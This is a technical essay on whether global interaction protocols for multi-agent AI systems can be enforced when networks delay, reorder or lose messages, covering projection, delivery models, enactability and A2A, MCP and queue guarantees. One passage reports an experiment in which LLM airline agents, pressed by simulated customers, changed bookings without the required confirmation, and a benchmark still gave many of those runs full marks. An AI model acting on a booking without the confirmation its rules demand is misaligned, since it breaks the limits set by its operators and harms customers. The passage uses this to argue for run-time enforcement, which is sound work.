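# Enforcing global interaction protocols for multi-agent AI systems when messages can be delayed, reordered or lost

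## Global protocols, local agents and the question of enforcement

An interaction protocol specifies who may send which message to whom in a conversation among several parties, and in what order. Engineers have long written such protocols for distributed software, and some now write them for groups of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that pass each other plans, reviews and results. The designer usually writes the protocol as if watching every message at once, but each agent knows only what it has sent and what has reached it, over a network that may delay, reorder or lose messages. Whether the agents can still carry out the protocol, each following only its own part, depends on both the protocol and the network.

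### A cancelled flat

*On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* (Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues, 2019) uses a rental platform to show how just two messages arriving out of order can cause a problem. Alice has booked Bob's flat in Montreal, but then finds that Carol has a cheaper and larger one. The platform lets her switch, but she must cancel with Bob before she books with Carol for the same dates, or she pays for a night at Bob's. Owners cannot contact each other, and guests can reach owners only through the platform. Alice sends the cancellation and then the reservation, but the reservation reaches Carol before the cancellation reaches Bob, so the platform charges Alice for the night at Bob's.

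Alice took "before" to be about sending. The platform also meant it to be about receiving. (There are further readings, and the booking protocol fares differently under them.) Written down, the exchange she meant to follow is

Alice → Bob: Cancel, then Alice → Carol: Reserve.

This is a global protocol, a single description of which role sends which message to which role, and in what order, from the viewpoint of an observer who sees everything. A role is a position in the protocol that an agent fills, so another guest's booking agent could fill the role "Alice" tomorrow. Each arrow stands for two events, a send and a receive, which happen at different times on a real network. Ferrando and colleagues mark a send with an exclamation mark and a receive with a question mark, so the first arrow stands for Cancel! by Alice and Cancel? by Bob.

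What each agent needs is its local protocol, the part of the global protocol that its role must follow, written as its own sends and receives. Projection is the procedure that derives it. In the simplest version one goes through the global protocol arrow by arrow for a given role, writes a send where that role is the sender and a receive where it is the receiver, and leaves out every other arrow. The connecting words ("then", "or") stay where they were. For the booking protocol this gives:

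| Role | Local protocol |
|---|---|
| Alice | Cancel! then Reserve! |
| Bob | Cancel? |
| Carol | Reserve? |

Now let the three run side by side. Alice's part fixes the order of her two sends, and no message can arrive before its sender has sent it. Nothing else constrains the four events, which leaves three possible orders:

- Cancel!, Cancel?, Reserve!, Reserve?
- Cancel!, Reserve!, Cancel?, Reserve?
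- Cancel!, Reserve!, Reserve?, Cancel?

The last of these runs cost Alice a night's rent, even though all three agents followed their local protocols exactly. No agent could have noticed the problem, because each agent's record of its own events is the same in all three runs. Bob receives a cancellation and Carol receives a reservation, but neither record shows which receipt came first. Two programs monitoring Bob's and Carol's messages separately couldn't detect the problem either, unless they shared what they observed.

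Real protocols also branch and repeat. Ferrando and colleagues continue the example with Carol asking for Alice's details. Alice sends Info, and Carol answers either Wrong, in which case Alice sends Info again, or Booked. Projection gives Alice "Info!, then either Wrong? and repeat, or Booked?", and gives Carol the same text with the marks swapped. Bob's part is empty. Carol is free to choose a branch, while Alice has to follow that choice, which she can do only because she learns it from Carol's reply. Much of the difficulty in the theory comes from roles that have to follow a choice but receive no message identifying it.

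### Charts and machines

Two formal objects recur in this literature. One is the message sequence chart, a diagram of one run. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes the charts as a standard of the International Telecommunication Union with both a visual notation and a formal semantics. Each role has a vertical line, called its lifeline, and each message is an arrow from a send on one lifeline to a receive on another. The chart requires only that events on each lifeline happen in order from top to bottom and that each send comes before its receive. The booking protocol therefore has a single chart, with three lifelines and two arrows, which covers all three of the orders listed above. For protocols with branches and loops, researchers combine simple charts into larger diagrams that represent sets of runs.

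A system of communicating state machines, a model that Brand and Zafiropulo proposed in 1983, describes the individual agents. Each role has one finite machine, and every step of a machine is a send or a receive. The standard version, also used in *Complete Multiparty Session Type Projection with Automata* (Li, Stutz and colleagues, 2023), has a separate first-in, first-out channel from each role to every other role. Other delivery rules are possible, and the choice matters. A send adds a message to the end of a channel. A receive removes the message at the front, and is possible only if the machine is waiting for that message. A configuration is a snapshot of the system, made up of the current state of every machine and the contents of every channel. It is final when every machine has reached one of its end states and every channel is empty.

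In the booking protocol, Alice's machine has three states, and Bob's and Carol's have two each. The system can reach seven configurations from the start. In one of them, Alice and Carol have finished, but Bob is still in his first state and Cancel is in the channel from Alice. The platform decides to charge her at this point. Bob then reads the message and the run ends normally.

Seven configurations are easy to inspect, but in general the channels can grow without limit. Li and colleagues point out that most verification problems for such systems, including deadlock freedom, are undecidable, so no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. This is a good reason to derive the machines from a global protocol instead of writing them separately and hoping to verify the combination afterwards.

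### When local parts add up to the whole

A global protocol is implementable if some set of local machines, one per role, reproduces it. Li and Wies (2026), in *Implementability of Global Distributed Protocols modulo Network Architectures*, make this precise with two conditions, both relative to a given kind of network. The first is protocol fidelity. If L stands for the set of complete runs, including those that go on for ever, then

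L(local machines running together) = L(global protocol).

The other condition is that no sequence of steps from the start leads to a deadlock, a state in which the run is unfinished but no agent can take a step.

The machines must do this using only the protocol's own messages. Ferrando and colleagues include "with no additional communication" in their definition, and Li and Wies rule out "covert coordination". Without this restriction the problem would be trivial, because Bob could send Carol an extra message saying that the cancellation had arrived, and Carol could wait for that message before looking at any reservation.

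Because the fidelity condition is an equality, the machines must be able to produce every run that the designer allowed, and no others. An agent for Carol that accepts whatever details Alice sends, and never answers Wrong, breaks no rule in any particular run, but the group fails the condition because the permitted runs in which Carol answers Wrong can no longer occur. *Characterizing Implementability of Global Protocols with Infinite States and Data* (2024) mentions a relaxed notion, protocol refinement, in which the machines' runs need only be among the permitted ones, and Ferrando and colleagues call a protocol weakly enactable in much the same situation. A designer who mainly wants to exclude bad runs may find the relaxed version sufficient, but it also accepts groups that do less than the designer wanted.

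Papers on implementability, realisability, enactability and projectability address nearly the same question under different names. They differ mostly in what they hold fixed. Li and Wies, for instance, require only that some suitable set of local machines exists, while Ferrando and colleagues test the particular local protocols that their projection yields, and concede that the projection is sometimes stricter than necessary.

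Two small protocols from Li and colleagues show how fidelity and deadlock freedom can fail separately. Each has roles p, q and r, and p chooses a branch by sending q either message o or message m.

In the protocol that breaks fidelity, p and q each then send r the message o. On one branch r should receive q's message first, and on the other p's. Because the two sends are independent, the messages can arrive in either order on either branch, and r cannot learn which branch p chose. A machine for r that can complete both branches therefore has to accept both orders. Every agent still finishes, but the group produces some runs that the designer had excluded, in which p chose m and r heard from q first.

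In the protocol that deadlocks, r has to send q the same letter that p sent. But r receives no messages, so it has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, q waits for a letter that never arrives. Having r send the same letter on both branches fixes this protocol, because r no longer needs to know what p chose.

Two further errors have names of their own. Barbanera (2026), in *Safe Composition of CFSM Systems via Partial Gateways*, defines them for communicating state machines:

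- An orphan message is one that nobody will ever receive. Every machine has reached an end state and some channel still holds a message.
- An unspecified reception is a message that arrives when the receiver is not ready for it. A machine is waiting to receive, and every channel it could read from has at its front a message that the machine cannot accept in its current state.

The wrong guess by r causes an unspecified reception, because q needs an o but the first message in the channel is an m. Barbanera gives a home automation example of an orphan message, in which a pair of forwarding machines connects two systems that are each free of orphan messages. One forwarder can either wait for a humidity setting from the other or send a message of its own. If it sends without waiting, all the machines reach their end states and the setting stays in the channel unread.

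Definitions of deadlock differ on whether these cases count. Barbanera reserves the word for configurations in which all channels are empty and every machine is waiting for a message. Li and colleagues apply it to any non-final configuration that allows no further step. Because a final configuration must have empty channels, their definition includes a system that halts with an orphan message, as well as one brought to a complete stop by an unspecified reception. It does not cover an unspecified reception that blocks one role while the others keep exchanging messages, since the system can still take a step.

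### Generating, checking and monitoring

Even if suitable local protocols exist, something has to make each agent follow its own. There are broadly three ways to do this.

One approach is to generate the agent's program from the local protocol. The toolchain in *Statically Verified Refinements for Multiparty Protocols* (2020) turns a protocol written in Scribble, a language for describing protocols, into a communicating state machine for one chosen participant. It then generates a programming interface from the state machine. The developer supplies functions that fit this interface and the code that connects the participant to the others.

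Alternatively, the developer writes the program and a tool checks it against the local protocol before the program runs. This is the original idea of session types, which treat a protocol as a programming type, like "integer" or "text". A program that sends the wrong message then fails to compile, much as a program that adds a number to a word would. *Multiparty Session Programming with Global Protocol Combinators* (2020) does this in the language OCaml, whose ordinary type checker compares each program with the behaviour its role requires.

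Both approaches require control over the agent's code, or at least the ability to read it. *Behavioural Types for Heterogeneous Systems (Position Paper)* (Fowler, Haller and colleagues, 2024) discusses a travel-booking system in which the developers write the customer's program and the travel agent's, while another company runs the flight provider and exposes only an interface. When an agent's code is unavailable in this way, the remaining option is to monitor the agent as it runs. A monitor is a program that runs beside the agent, holds the local protocol as a state machine, checks each incoming and outgoing message against it, and drops or reports any that does not fit. *Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols* (van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre, 2023) describes how to derive one such monitor per participant from the global protocol, for components whose internal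 structure is unknown.

A language model is an unusual case of such a component because its developer may have all its code and still be unable to predict what it will send next. Sikaroudi (2026) argues in *Concordat* that session types rely on every party being a program that a tool can type-check. A language model is not such a program, so its side of the protocol needs to be enforced at run time. The paper supports this with an experiment on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The agent's instructions included the airline's policy, which required an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. When simulated customers pushed back the first time the agent asked ("just do it and stop asking"), the standard agent made changes without a yes in 13 of 50 tasks with gpt-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. When the customers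 were cooperative, the agent running on Haiku never broke the rule.

Sikaroudi's own agent, which got access to the booking-changing tools only after a yes, made no unconfirmed changes. This result is weak evidence, since the same keyword test both granted access and counted the violations. The more important finding is that the standard agent failed and the benchmark mostly missed it. In the first series with Haiku, 8 of the 13 tasks with violations still received full marks because the booking ended up as expected. The tests covered conversations between one agent and one customer, on one set of tasks, under a kind of pressure that Sikaroudi devised, so they do not measure how often a group of agents would break a shared protocol. Still, the failures make it hard to rely on a protocol that exists only as text in a prompt.

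Generated programs can still use language models. Bollig and colleagues generate a local program for each agent, which calls the model as a function at fixed points. In their example, a planner's model writes a plan and decides whether a human should review it. Both outputs are unpredictable, but the generated program does the sending and receiving, and Bollig and colleagues prove that the agents cannot deadlock whichever way the model decides. To guarantee this, they add messages to the designer's protocol. The proof does not cover the quality of the plan, and it holds only if the model cannot send messages except through the program. In many agents, however, developers give the model a messaging tool and let it choose what to send, to whom and when. For those agents, the local protocol has to be enforced where messages enter and leave, while the agent is running.

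## What messaging layers guarantee about delivery and order

Alice paid for a night at Bob's because her reservation overtook her cancellation. Some networks prevent this reordering. A network's delivery model is the set of rules for how it may delay and reorder messages. Most of the standard models differ only in how many queues hold the messages in transit and which agents share a queue.

### From a single slot to a bag

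In synchronous communication, a send and its receive are one event, as in a telephone call. There is no buffer, so a sender has to wait until the receiver is ready. A one-slot buffer shared by all agents is very similar. Alice can put Cancel in the slot while Bob is busy, which synchronous communication forbids, but nobody can send anything else until Bob takes it out. As long as receivers take every message, the two models produce the same sequences of events. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso, 2025) defines synchronous communication as the rule that each receive comes directly after its send. Under this rule, the booking has only one possible order: Cancel!, Cancel?, Reserve!, Reserve?.

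If the slot is replaced with a single global queue that is unbounded and first-in, first-out, Alice can send both messages before either arrives, so Cancel!, Reserve!, Cancel?, Reserve? becomes possible. Carol still cannot get the reservation first, because it is behind the cancellation in the queue. *A Partial Order View of Message-Passing Communication Models* (Di Giusto, Ferré and colleagues, 2022) compares this model to a bus that all participants share, but notes that a single queue for a whole system would be inefficient and unrealistic.

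A senderbox gives each agent one outgoing queue, from which the receivers collect their messages. Alice's two messages still share a queue, so she is safe. But messages from different senders can now overtake each other. Suppose Dan, another guest, sends Bob a Query just after Alice sends Cancel. The run Cancel!, Query!, Query?, Cancel? is possible with senderboxes but not with one global queue. Li and Wies mention work stealing, where idle workers in a parallel program take jobs from a busy one, as a use of this layout.

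A mailbox instead gives each agent one incoming queue. Bob must now read Cancel before Query. But Cancel and Reserve are in different mailboxes, so this model allows the run that cost Alice money (Cancel!, Reserve!, Reserve?, Cancel?), which both the global queue and the senderbox forbid. The programming language Erlang has built-in mailboxes.

In the mailbox model, a message counts as sent when it enters the queue. If messages have to cross a network first, a queue on Bob's machine preserves only the order in which they arrived, which may differ from the order in which they were sent. An agent with an inbox may therefore not have a mailbox in this sense. The 2022 paper mentions a shared real-time clock or a global agreement on the order of events as ways to implement a true mailbox across machines.

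One send causally precedes another if the same agent made both in that order, or if a chain of messages leads from the first to the second. Under causal delivery, when two messages have the same receiver and one was causally first, the receiver gets that one first. No chain connects Alice's Cancel to Dan's Query, so Bob may get them in either order, which a mailbox forbids. The rule also does not apply to Cancel and Reserve, because they have different receivers, so Carol may read Reserve before Bob reads Cancel, which a senderbox forbids.

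To implement causal delivery, the network has to track these chains. *A Map of Asynchronous Communication Models* (Chevrou, Hurault and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which each message carries a history, the set of messages sent causally before it. The receiving side can then hold a message back until all messages in its history with the same receiver have arrived.

Peer-to-peer FIFO has one queue for each ordered pair of agents, so n agents need n(n − 1) queues. Imagine a planner that sends a coder a Draft and then sends a reviewer a Notice. The reviewer reads the Notice and sends the coder Comments. Peer-to-peer FIFO allows the run

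Draft!, Notice!, Notice?, Comments!, Comments?, Draft?

in which the coder gets comments on a draft it has not seen. Each of the three queues carries only one message, so nothing in any queue is out of order. Causal delivery forbids the run, because a chain leads from the sending of Draft, through Notice, to the sending of Comments.

In a bag, any message in transit may arrive next. If the planner sends Draft and then Correction to the coder, the coder may receive Correction first (the run Draft!, Correction!, Correction?, Draft?), which peer-to-peer FIFO forbids. Li and Wies point out that dividing the bag by sender or receiver makes no difference, because each message already carries both names.

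The table shows which of these runs each model allows.

| Delivery model | Cancel and Reserve in transit together | Reserve overtakes Cancel | Query overtakes Cancel | Comments overtake Draft | Correction overtakes Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous or one-slot | no | no | no | no | no |
| One global queue | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Senderbox | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Mailbox | yes | yes | no | no | no |
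| Causal | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Peer-to-peer FIFO | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bag | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Which models contain which

For the models built from queues, the 2022 paper has a compact notation that makes the comparison easy. A function buf gives the queue that a message from p to q goes into:

- peer-to-peer FIFO: buf(p, q) = (p, q)
- senderbox: buf(p, q) = p
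- mailbox: buf(p, q) = q
- one global queue: buf(p, q) = 0

Merging two queues can remove possible runs but never add any, because a message at the front of the merged queue would also have been at the front of its original queue. Merging the peer-to-peer queues by sender gives senderboxes, and merging them by receiver gives mailboxes. Merging all the senderboxes or all the mailboxes gives the global queue.

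Causal delivery needs a separate argument because it is not a layout of queues. Every mailbox run is causal, because a message whose sending causally came first also enters the receiver's queue first. Senderbox runs are causal too. If two different senders each send Bob a message, and a causal chain leads from the first send to the second, that chain must leave the first sender through either the earlier message or one behind it in the same queue. Either way, Bob has received the earlier message before the second sender sends the later one. Every causal run also satisfies peer-to-peer FIFO, because two messages from one agent to another are always causally ordered.

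The models therefore form a line from strictest to loosest, except that senderbox and mailbox cannot be ranked against each other. The table shows that each allows a run that the other forbids. Chevrou and colleagues proved the inclusions from one-slot to bag in Rodin, a tool that checks proofs by machine. They conclude that a safety property, meaning that some bad thing never happens, remains true when a stricter network replaces a looser one. Properties that require something to happen eventually may not remain true, and a protocol may become implementable or stop being implementable whether the network becomes stricter or looser. The list of models is far from complete. Engels, Mauw and Reniers define 50 in *A Hierarchy of Communication Models for Message Sequence Charts*.

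The senderbox and mailbox models can be ranked if one compares charts instead of runs. A chart fits a delivery model if the model allows at least one of the orders the chart permits. Alice's booking fits the senderbox because Bob can read Cancel before Carol reads Reserve. Di Giusto and colleagues proved in 2022 that every chart that fits the senderbox also fits the mailbox, and that the two models accept the same charts when receivers read every message. If Bob never reads Cancel, Carol can still read Reserve from her own mailbox, but in a senderbox the unread Cancel blocks every message behind it.

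Comparing charts is enough for the agents, because each agent's own record is the same in every order a chart allows. But the rental platform's charge depends on whether Bob or Carol reads first, and for a rule like that, the senderbox gives protection that the mailbox does not.

### Loss and duplication

All of these models are about order. Loss and duplication are separate issues, and a network may guarantee order, delivery or the absence of duplicates without guaranteeing the others. Chevrou and colleagues assume that no agent receives the same message twice. Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso mention loss, duplication and corruption as errors that one can add to a delivery model.

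Guarantees about delivery and order overlap in one case. Under the usual definition of peer-to-peer FIFO, if the coder never receives Draft, it never receives Correction, because Draft stays at the front of the queue. A network that drops Draft and delivers Correction therefore violates peer-to-peer FIFO, even though no two messages have arrived in the wrong order. A bag allows this because Draft may still be on its way.

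Engineers usually describe loss and duplication by how often a message can arrive. With at-most-once delivery, the sender transmits each message only once, so a message may get lost but the sender creates no copies. With at-least-once delivery, the sender keeps the message and resends it until the receiver acknowledges it. This guards against loss as long as the sender keeps trying, but it can produce copies. If Carol receives Reserve but her acknowledgement gets lost, Alice's program sends Reserve again, and Carol may book the flat twice.

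Effectively-once delivery, which vendors often call exactly-once, combines at-least-once delivery with a receiver that filters out duplicates. Every message carries an identifier, and the receiver ignores any message whose identifier it has already processed, so a message takes effect once even if it arrives several times. The receiver must record the identifier and the effect together. If Carol's program makes the booking and crashes before recording the identifier, the next copy causes another booking. The receiver must also keep identifiers for longer than any sender might keep retrying.

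Removing duplicate messages does not restore the order in which they were sent. Suppose the first transmission of Draft gets lost, Correction gets through, and then the planner's program sends Draft again. The coder receives each message exactly once but in the wrong order.

### What agents get from A2A, MCP and message queues

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which one agent, the client, asks another to do a task and follows its progress. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (DRAFT v1.0)* defines two ways for the working agent to send updates unprompted. It can stream them to the client in small pieces as the work goes on, or it can use push notifications, sending each update as an HTTP POST request to a web address the client has supplied.

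When a stream is a single HTTP response, its contents stay in order because they travel over one connection. Push notifications are separate requests, which HTTP does not order, so two notifications about the same task can arrive out of order even if the agent sent them a second apart. The agents' own software has to enforce any order between them, for example by having the sender wait for a reply to each notification before posting the next. The client sets up notifications task by task, as Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents, and updates on different tasks have even less to keep them in order.

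A client that reconnects may have missed updates while it was disconnected. One Go library for writing A2A agents handles this by sending a snapshot of the task as the first event when a client resubscribes, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *a2aproject/a2a-go v1.0.0-alpha.2*. This is a pre-release version, and other implementations may differ. A snapshot shows the task's current state, which is enough for a client that only wants the result. It may not be enough for a monitor that checks the order of updates, because different sequences can lead to the same state.

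Clients of the same A2A agent can also use different transports and protocol versions. The agent publishes a card that may list several interfaces, and each client uses the first one it supports, according to an August 2026 guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. A client must also state the protocol version in every request, and a request that omits it is treated as version 0.3, not 1.0. Because the rules may differ between clients, a designer who relies on a delivery guarantee has to check which interface and version each client actually uses.

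The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Its specification of 25 November 2025 let a server attach an identifier to each event on an HTTP stream. A client that lost its connection could then name the last event it had received, and the server could resend what came after it. Servers did not have to support identifiers or resending, so recovery depended on the implementation. The server had to send each message on only one stream and could not replay it on another. This prevented duplicates across streams but did not set the order of messages sent on different streams.

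Designers who want firmer guarantees can put a message queue between the agents, such as Amazon's Simple Queue Service. Its standard queues may deliver messages out of order and more than once, so they behave like a bag with copies. Its FIFO queues keep the order among messages that senders have given the same label, and discard a repeat that the sender submits within five minutes. If all messages to the coder carry one label, the queue works as a mailbox in which a message counts as sent once the service accepts it. A separate label for each sender gives peer-to-peer FIFO.

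Even a FIFO queue can redeliver a message if the receiver does not confirm within a time limit that it has finished processing the message. The default limit is thirty seconds, which an agent can easily exceed if it calls a language model several times before confirming.

### An ordered transport with unordered delivery

TCP, the transport protocol under much of the web, delivers the data on each connection complete and in order while the connection lasts. However, agents that talk over HTTP may not have even peer-to-peer FIFO in an ordinary web deployment.

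Suppose the planner has two messages to send the coder, Draft and then Correction. A load balancer distributes incoming requests between two copies of the coder's server program, A and B. Both copies pass messages to the same coding agent, and each replies to the planner only after passing the message on. The planner's program resends a request if it gets no reply within ten seconds. Under the protocol, a message counts as received when it enters the agent's input.

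1. The planner's program posts Draft. The load balancer picks server A, which accepts the request and then stalls before passing it on.
2. Two seconds later, without waiting for a reply, the program posts Correction over another connection. The load balancer picks server B, which passes Correction to the agent and replies.
3. Ten seconds after the first request, the program still has no reply for Draft and posts it again. This time the load balancer picks server B, and the agent gets Draft.
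4. Server A recovers and passes on the original Draft.

The agent has received Correction, then Draft twice. TCP's guarantee held on every connection, but it didn't cover the order between connections or what server A did with the request after it arrived. From the agent's side, the whole path behaves like a bag that can also duplicate messages.

If the two servers share a record of message identifiers, they can drop the extra Draft, but Correction still comes first. The planner can prevent this by waiting for the coder's reply to Draft before it posts Correction. The servers still need the shared record in that case, because server A may release the original Draft after Correction has arrived. Alternatively, the planner can number its messages to the coder, so that the servers can hold back number 2 until number 1 has gone through, but then one missing message blocks all the later ones.

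Either remedy guarantees only peer-to-peer FIFO order between the planner and the coder. While Draft is stuck in server A, the planner can still send the reviewer a Notice, and the reviewer's Comments can reach the coder before Draft does. The planner could also prevent this by waiting for the coder's reply before writing to anyone, but then one stalled server would delay the planner's messages to every other agent.

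## What "before" means in a protocol

To tell whether a network keeps messages in good enough order, a designer first has to know which order the protocol requires. "M1 before M2" leaves this open, because each message has a send and a receive, and "before" could refer to either. Desai and Singh (2008), in *On the Enactability of Business Protocols*, distinguish four readings:

- Receive before send (RS): M1 reaches its receiver before anyone sends M2.
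- Send before send (SS): the sender of M1 acts before the sender of M2.
- Receive before receive (RR): M1 reaches its receiver before M2 reaches its own.
- Send before receive (SR): the sender of M1 acts before M2 reaches its receiver.

Suppose role a sends M1 to b, and role c sends M2 to d. Since a message can't arrive before it is sent, the two sends and two arrivals can happen in six orders.

| Row | Order of events | RS | SS | RR | SR |
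|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1!, M1?, M2!, M2? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | M1!, M2!, M1?, M2? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | M1!, M2!, M2?, M1? | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | M2!, M1!, M1?, M2? | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | M2!, M1!, M2?, M1? | no | no | no | yes |
| 6 | M2!, M2?, M1!, M1? | no | no | no | no |

RS implies the other three readings. SS and RR each imply SR, but neither implies the other. A designer can also require both SS and RR, which allows only rows 1 and 2. Alice had SS in mind when she cancelled Bob's flat, but the rental platform charged her for breaking RR.

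### Strong and weak enactability

Ferrando and colleagues test a protocol against a reading and a delivery model at once. A trace is one possible order of sends and receives. Let R be the set of traces that the global protocol allows under the chosen reading, P the set of complete traces that the projected local protocols can produce side by side, and N the set of traces that the delivery model allows. The protocol is strongly enactable if

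P ∩ N = R ∩ N

and weakly enactable if

P ∩ N ⊆ R ∩ N.

Weak enactability is thus a relaxed form of fidelity, in which the agents may be unable to produce some of the allowed runs.

When parts of a protocol run in parallel, Ferrando and colleagues work out R by interleaving the parts' events freely. They apply the reading only between the last messages of one part and the first messages of the part that follows it. This avoids adding constraints that the designer did not specify. For example, if "M1 then M2" runs in parallel with M3, listing the three possible orders of whole messages and then splitting each message into a send and a receive would, under RS, prevent M3 from being in transit at the same time as M2.

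This means that in longer protocols SR, unlike the other three readings, does not carry over from neighbouring messages to distant ones. For "M1 then M2 then M3", the order M2!, M3!, M3?, M1!, M1?, M2? satisfies SR between M1 and M2 and between M2 and M3, even though M3 arrives before anyone sends M1.

### The booking protocol under each reading

In the booking protocol, M1 is Cancel and M2 is Reserve. The local protocols allow three orders, rows 1, 2 and 3, which make up P. SS allows exactly these rows, so the protocol is strongly enactable under Alice's reading on any of the networks.

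Under RR, the designer allows rows 1, 2 and 4. The agents can produce row 3, in which the reservation overtakes the cancellation, but not row 4, in which Alice sends the reservation first. P and R therefore match only if the network rules out rows 3 and 4. The one-slot buffer, the global queue and the senderbox do this because they deliver Alice's messages in the order she sent them. With these three, Ferrando and colleagues' program rates the booking as strongly enactable under RR. With a mailbox, causal delivery or a bag, the booking is not even weakly enactable.

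RS is harder to satisfy because Alice's local protocol lets her send Reserve while Cancel is still in transit, and only the one-slot buffer prevents that. SR, by contrast, permits Alice to send Reserve first, which she never does, so outside the one-slot model the protocol is only weakly enactable.

### Two senders and one receiver

Desai and Singh give a purchasing example in which a shipper must have a merchant's order before it receives a customer's request for the status of that order:

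Merchant → Shipper: Order, then Customer → Shipper: StatusRequest.

Here only the shipper takes part in both messages. Its local protocol is to receive Order and then StatusRequest, while the merchant and customer can each send at any time. P therefore consists of rows 1, 2 and 4, the same rows that RR allows.

SS forbids row 4, in which the customer sends first but the shipper receives the merchant's message first. Nothing in the customer's local protocol prevents this, so the network has to. As with Alice's and Dan's messages to Bob, only a one-slot buffer, a global queue or a mailbox guarantees that the two messages arrive in the order they were sent.

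The table that Ferrando and colleagues computed for this pattern gives the same result, with strong enactability under RR in all six delivery models and under SS only in these three. In their commentary, they correctly identify SS as the reading that needs these networks, but their explanation is wrong. They attribute the restriction to RR, on the grounds that only such networks can make the receiver get the first message before the second. The receiver can do that by itself in any of the models, by taking the messages in the right order. Ensuring the order of the two sends requires help from the network.

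Even the favourable results for the mailbox and the global queue do not guarantee that every run finishes. If the customer sends first, StatusRequest blocks the front of the queue while the shipper waits for Order, and the run never finishes. The definition does not count this as a failure because it compares only complete traces.

The shipper's freedom also depends on what "receive" means. Desai and Singh assume an inbox from which an agent may read messages in any order, as people do with email. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) seems to treat receipt as arrival. It concludes that nothing can guarantee RR for two messages from one sender to one receiver on an unordered network, while Ferrando and colleagues rate the same pattern as weakly enactable. The stricter conclusion applies to an agent whose incoming messages go straight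 into a language model's context, unless a program in front of the model holds back messages that arrive early.

### What eight small protocols show

Ferrando and colleagues ran their program on eight two-message protocols under six delivery models and four readings, producing 192 results. They left out peer-to-peer FIFO, but for these protocols it would give the same results as causal delivery, because two messages are too few to form a causal chain through a third agent.

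Six of the protocols are sequences. The table gives their results for a bag, where the agents get no help from the network.

| Sequence | Strongly enactable | Only weakly enactable | Not enactable |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → b, then b → c | RS | SS, RR, SR | – |
| a → b, then b → a | RS | SS, RR, SR | – |
| a → b, then a → c | SS | SR | RS, RR |
| a → b, then c → b | RR | SR | RS, SS |
| a → b, then c → a | SR | – | RS, SS, RR |
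| a → b, then a → b | – | SS, RR, SR | RS |

The results follow from what the common role does, because a role can order only its own events. If b receives M1 and then sends M2, it can enforce RS, which also guarantees the looser readings. If a sends both messages, it can enforce SS. If a sends M1 and later receives M2, it can enforce only SR. In the last sequence, a orders the sends and b orders the receives, so the agents satisfy both SS and RR. The sequence is still not strongly enactable under SS alone, because the agents never produce row 3, which SS allows.

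Desai and Singh had found the same pattern eleven years earlier by a different method. They wrote each protocol as a set of logical rules and asked which roles are "blind" to a message that matters to the order. They call the blindness malignant when the outcome depends on the reading. They call it benign when b receives M1 and then sends M2 to c, because the roles are correct even though c never sees M1. But c has to trust b, because c cannot tell if b is faulty and sends M2 too early.

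With the one-slot buffer, all eight protocols are strongly enactable under every reading. Each of the eight has a role common to both messages, and the result does not extend to all protocols without one. If a sends M1 to b and c sends M2 to d, then c can use the slot first, which all four readings forbid. Desai and Singh call this case fatal blindness. *Choreographies and Behavioural Contracts on the Way to Dynamic Updates* (2014) deals with it by requiring that, in a sequence, every interaction that can start the later part share a role with every interaction that can end the earlier part.

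The program is about 300 lines of Haskell and handles only protocols without loops. For example, it could not check the rest of Alice's booking, in which Carol may ask for her details repeatedly. The tables are best read as worked examples, small enough to verify by hand.

### Making every role take the same branch

The remaining two protocols are choices. Suppose a sends either M1 to b or M2 to c. Projection gives three local protocols:

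- a: M1! or M2!
- b: M1? or nothing
- c: nothing or M2?

If each role chooses independently at an "or", role a may send M1 while role b chooses the option in which nothing happens. Ferrando and colleagues prevent this with a decision structure, a copy of the protocol in which each "or" is marked left or right. All roles follow the same marks in a given run. The definition then collects the traces from every possible marking, and a protocol with N independent choices has 2^N markings. With these shared marks, the protocol is strongly enactable in every model and under every reading.

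The marks settle a choice only if the same agent sends the first message in both branches. In the other protocol, either a sends M1 to b or b sends M2 to a, but both may send at once. Desai and Singh call this nonlocal choice. The protocol fails in every model except the one-slot buffer, where the first agent to fill the slot decides for both.

A decision structure can also hide a real problem, because every role follows the marks whether or not a message has told it which branch to take. Bravetti's *Choreography Projection and Contract Refinement* gives an example that can be recast with a planner, a coder and a reviewer. The planner sends either a Draft to the coder or a Notice to the reviewer, and in both cases the coder then sends Code to the reviewer. If the planner chooses the Notice, the coder receives no message. Under the decision structure it should send Code at once, but an actual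 coder cannot tell whether the planner chose the Notice or a Draft is still on its way.

Bravetti reports a stricter rule from joint work with Lanese and Zavattaro, which requires the same roles to appear in both branches. This excludes the coder's dilemma, but also the harmless choice between b and c above, where the role that receives no message has nothing to do. *On Global Types and Multi-Party Session* (2012) makes a related complaint, that such conditions depend only on how a protocol is written and so may treat equivalent protocols differently.

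### Whether RS should be the standard

Desai and Singh adopt RS as their "standard of correctness" and call it the safest reading, since roles that satisfy it also satisfy the other three readings. RS also leads to a simple test for sequences. The sender of each message must be able to tell, from the messages it has sent or received, that everything required earlier has happened.

Ferrando and colleagues also use their tables to argue for RS. It is the only reading under which no protocol is only weakly enactable, and they take weak results as a sign that a reading permits more than the agents can do. But RS cannot give a weak result for sequences. It already puts both events of M1 before both events of M2, so the local protocols cannot be stricter than the reading and must either match it or break it. Outside the one-slot model, four of the six sequences break it on every network. The absence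 of weak results is therefore no evidence that RS suits the protocols better.

Many of the weak results under other readings also come from requiring the agents to be able to produce every permitted order. Suppose a protocol has M1 from a to b, followed by M2 from b to c. RR permits b to send M2 before receiving M1, but b always waits, so the protocol is only weakly enactable. A designer who asked for RR would hardly mind that b never sends M2 early.

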